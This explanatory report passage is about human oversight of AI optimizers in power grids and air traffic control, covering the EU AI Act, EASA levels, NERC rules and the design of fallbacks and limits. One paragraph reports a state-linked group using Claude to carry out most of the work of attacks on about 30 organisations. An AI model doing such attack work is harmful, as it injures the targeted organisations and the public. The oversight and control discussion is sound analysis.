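The EU AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and, where relevant, build in limits that the system cannot override. The people overseeing them must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

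Article 14 of the Act requires, among other things, that an overseer be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. Other articles require the system to log events automatically and the organisation using it to keep the logs for at least six months.

The duty to provide a safe stop could be the hardest of these for a densely run network to meet. In an airspace sector with more aircraft than a controller can handle, stopping the software is safe only if something else keeps the aircraft apart while traffic falls. A stop button would serve the rule's purpose only if the network also had that protection or carried less traffic.

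However, the Act's list of infrastructure does not include air traffic or railways, which the EU mostly regulates under their own safety laws. Even for power grids, it is debatable which optimizers count as safety components. A program that keeps lines within their limits probably counts, but one that only picks the cheapest of several safe plans might not, and a single dispatch program often does both.

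The Act as passed set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems, until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so they may not bind operators from the original date.

### Levels of authority

For aviation, the European regulator EASA has published guidance that classifies AI by how much authority the person keeps.

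| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyzes information | Full |
| 1B | Supports decisions, for example with recommendations | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person if necessary | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None in operation |

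The 2024 edition of this guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, the first step toward binding rules.

SMART's recommendations pass through three levels of human review, so it would probably be at level 1B if EASA's scale applied in the United States. The software planned for Maastricht would fully control routine flights, which would put it at 2B or higher.

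The official level describes what people are allowed to do, which can differ from what they do in practice. If staff accept nearly every recommendation within seconds, a level 1B system has much the same effect as one that acts on its own. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that staff have stopped checking, since the recommendations may be good. To find out, a regulator could have managers insert a few known bad recommendations during simulator sessions and count how many of them the staff catch.

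Sharma and Pursiainen propose that the human role depend on the task. AI would act alone, with safeguards, where people are too slow, such as in balancing a grid within milliseconds. In steady operation, a person would supervise and could take over. After a failure, the system would need a person's approval to restore service. In a crisis, people would set the AI's goals and limits.

Nobody has tested this proposal as a whole. Mandatory approval can also produce more requests than staff can handle, as Waymo found when its cars stalled. A grid restoration could similarly generate dozens of requests at once, so a rule that requires approval also has to ensure there are enough qualified people for the busiest hour.

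### Control-room rules in North America

North American grids have no reliability standard specifically for AI in control rooms. But NERC's existing standards assume that people are in charge, and they already determine much about who could overrule an optimizer.

Under these standards, certified operators must fill the control-room positions that affect reliability. Plants and local grid organisations must comply with the transmission operator's operating instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If they can't comply, they must tell the transmission operator.

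This right to refuse is narrow. A plant operator who thinks an instruction is inefficient must still follow it. That limit is justified because the cut in demand that could have contained the 2003 blackout would have worked only if people had obeyed within minutes. But it also depends on whoever gives the order having good judgment and a wider view. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so an AI's recommendation binds nobody until a person issues it. If that person forwards every recommendation unread, the operators who receive them must still comply.

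CISA's guidance deals with AI directly, but it is voluntary. It warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. False alarms from AI can also distract operators, and regulations may require an audit trail of AI decisions that is difficult to produce. In the current uses the guidance surveys, predictive models typically work close to the equipment and language models in business systems, sometimes with data exported from the control network. The site-wide uses it describes include advising control-room staff.

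NAES, a company that runs power plants, interprets the guidance to mean that a plant needs a defined way to go back to operating without the AI. Operators should know when the AI is unreliable, be able to check its output against other sensors, and be able to keep the plant running if the AI fails.

### One system to audit or many people

The best oversight argument for central AI is that people can test, log and correct one system for everyone who uses it. Suppose an optimizer makes a million decisions a year, and a flaw makes one in 100,000 of them dangerous. Its owner would see about ten cases a year, all with the same cause, and one correction would fix that cause everywhere. Now suppose 1,000 operators make 1,000 decisions each a year, with the same rate of dangerous errors, but each has a different bad habit. There would still be about ten cases a year, but each operator would make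 such an error only about once a century, so an auditor would find ten unrelated mistakes and have little to correct.

People also leave a poor record of their reasoning. Air traffic centers record their radio and telephone calls, but a recording doesn't show why a controller thought a gap between aircraft was large enough. After the 2003 blackout, establishing what staff at four organizations had known took a binational task force.

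People often fail to audit systems even when they could. NATS had specified how its flight-planning software should handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer left out a check when it rewrote the program, and neither NATS nor the regulator noticed. A single change to a central system can correct an error everywhere, but it can also introduce one everywhere.

Operators sometimes check each other, which is the argument for having many of them, but the accident record suggests that a warning is not enough. AEP phoned FirstEnergy twice about the shared line, and the Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that the collision-avoidance unit was advising a climb. In both cases, someone noticed the conflict but lacked the authority to settle it. Operators who check a central system would have the same problem if the people they warned were free to ignore them.

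### Attackers, suppliers and objectives

Central control also gives attackers a single target. CISA warns in its guidance that gathering operational data in a central place creates a risk, because an attacker can use the data to plan more precise damage.

A central system can usually afford better defenses than regional ones, so which is safer depends on how one weighs average losses against worst losses. If 22 regional systems each had a 5% chance of a successful attack in a year, they would suffer 1.1 regional failures a year on average. A single national system with a 1% chance would average only 0.22, counting each national failure as 22 regional ones, but it would lose the whole country about once a century. If attacks on the regions are independent, all 22 would practically never fail together. But if the regions run the same software, one method of attack may work on all of them, so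 they would have weaker defenses than a central system and could still all fail together.

In December 2015, attackers broke into three separate electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. The attack did not involve AI, but it is evidence that one attack can cause outages at several separate companies and that local manual control is valuable for restoring power.

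AI reduces the work needed to attack many places at once. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, but AI models have become considerably better at attacking networks since then. If a skilled team needs a month to break into one control center, it needs nearly two years to break into 22 different ones. Software that can run 22 attacks in parallel removes most of that delay. Separate systems therefore still limit the damage of each break-in, but they no longer slow attackers down as much.

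The optimizer's access is another weak point. In a June 2026 survey by the security company Netwrix, reported by Utility Dive, three-quarters of organisations said they weren't fully overseeing the accounts that AI tools use. Companies that used AI widely were also more likely to have had a data breach in the past year, 43% compared with 11%. The higher rate may partly reflect that these companies are bigger and have more to steal, and Netwrix sells products for managing such accounts. Even so, an organisation that doesn't know what its AI can access will find it hard to cut off that access in an emergency.

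Dependence on one supplier is a less obvious risk, because the supplier may raise its price, stop supporting an old version or change the software without explanation. A customer whose staff no longer know how to plan without the system has little power to object. A contract can help if it gives the customer the logs, the right to test each new version and the ability to keep running the old one.

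A wrong objective can do damage even when the software works correctly. In the two-area dispatch example, if each undelivered megawatt-hour costs $10,000, the reserve pays for itself when the line fails more than once in 1,500 hours. If someone enters $1,000 by mistake, the threshold becomes once in 150 hours, and the program will drop the reserve even if the line fails every week. A central optimizer would make this mistake in every area on the same day. Separate planners could all make it too if they copied the figure from one manual, but otherwise somebody would probably object. A simple way to guard against this is to require an outside review of any change to the objective, as regulators already do for many technical standards.

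### Designs that divide the authority

Several designs keep some of the efficiency of a central plan while limiting what can go wrong.

| Design | What it mainly protects against | Use without AI | Use with AI coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the center may order | Wrong objectives and hijacked systems | Power lines' operating limits | Pilot projects at data centers |
| Local right to refuse | Plans that miss local information | NERC's operating rules | SMART |
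| Staged rollout | Faults that appear early | US electricity markets | SMART, but faster than first indicated |
| Backup of a different design | Faults in the main software | NATS radar and radio | Mostly proposed |
| Regions able to run alone | Loss of the center or its network | Western US balancing areas | Mostly proposed |

The data-center pilots illustrate limits on a coordinator because both sides wanted protection from the other. Emerald AI makes software that passes a utility's requests to data centers and slows or moves their computing work to save power. In a British test, the software cut one AI workload's power by over a third in under a minute. The utility and the data center agree in advance on the largest cut, the minimum notice, and how often and how long cuts may last. The data center also sets a minimum power level for its critical work, and no request may cut power below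 it.

Such limits hold whether the request comes from a sound optimizer, a faulty one or an intruder, provided that equipment the optimizer cannot reprogram enforces them. But many permitted orders can still add up to a dangerous one, so the total also needs a limit. Silicon Valley Power, a California utility, serves 58 data centers. If each cut its demand by 5 megawatts in the same minute, the grid would have 290 megawatts too much generation.

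The same utility, which plans a pilot with Emerald AI, also demands full control of the circuit breaker that feeds a data center if the center wants a faster connection and more capacity, its chief operating officer, Chris Karwick, told Utility Dive. Data centers resist because a sudden loss of power can damage expensive hardware. Anuja Ratnayake of the Electric Power Research Institute, which helps run the pilots, said that instantly disconnecting a very large center would cause problems for the grid too. The utility and the data centers have agreed on limits for ordinary days but still dispute who makes the final decision in an emergency.

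Local refusals cause more disruption as planning becomes more centralized. When one sector rejects its part of a joint plan, the aircraft still have to go somewhere, and the instructions given to neighboring sectors may no longer be safe. The optimizer needs time to compute a new plan, and each sector needs a safe default to follow until then. A refusal also has to reach the optimizer as data, because if a controller refuses by telephone, the next plan may contain the same instruction.

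A staged rollout limits how many places a new fault can harm, but it often misses rare faults. Suppose a fault appears on average once every 100 months that a control center uses the software. A two-month trial at one center has about a 2% chance of revealing it. After a national launch to 22 centers, it would appear in about four and a half months on average. A cautious rollout should therefore include a way to return every center to the old system, even after a successful trial.

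The safest backup may be much simpler than the optimizer. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an ISO technical report on using conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. In a grid, the backup could be a program that only holds the last safe plan and starts reserves. The grid would lose most of the optimizer's savings while the backup ran, but engineers could test it thoroughly. It would still need a data source that doesn't fail when the optimizer's does.

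To run alone, a region needs local reserves, trained staff and authority to separate from the center. Operators who disconnect because they distrust the central plan may save their own region but take away power that its neighbors were counting on. If every region waits for permission, a failed center may be unable to give it. Rules can set measurable conditions for separation in advance, such as a frequency limit or a set number of minutes without valid data, and require regions to practise it together.
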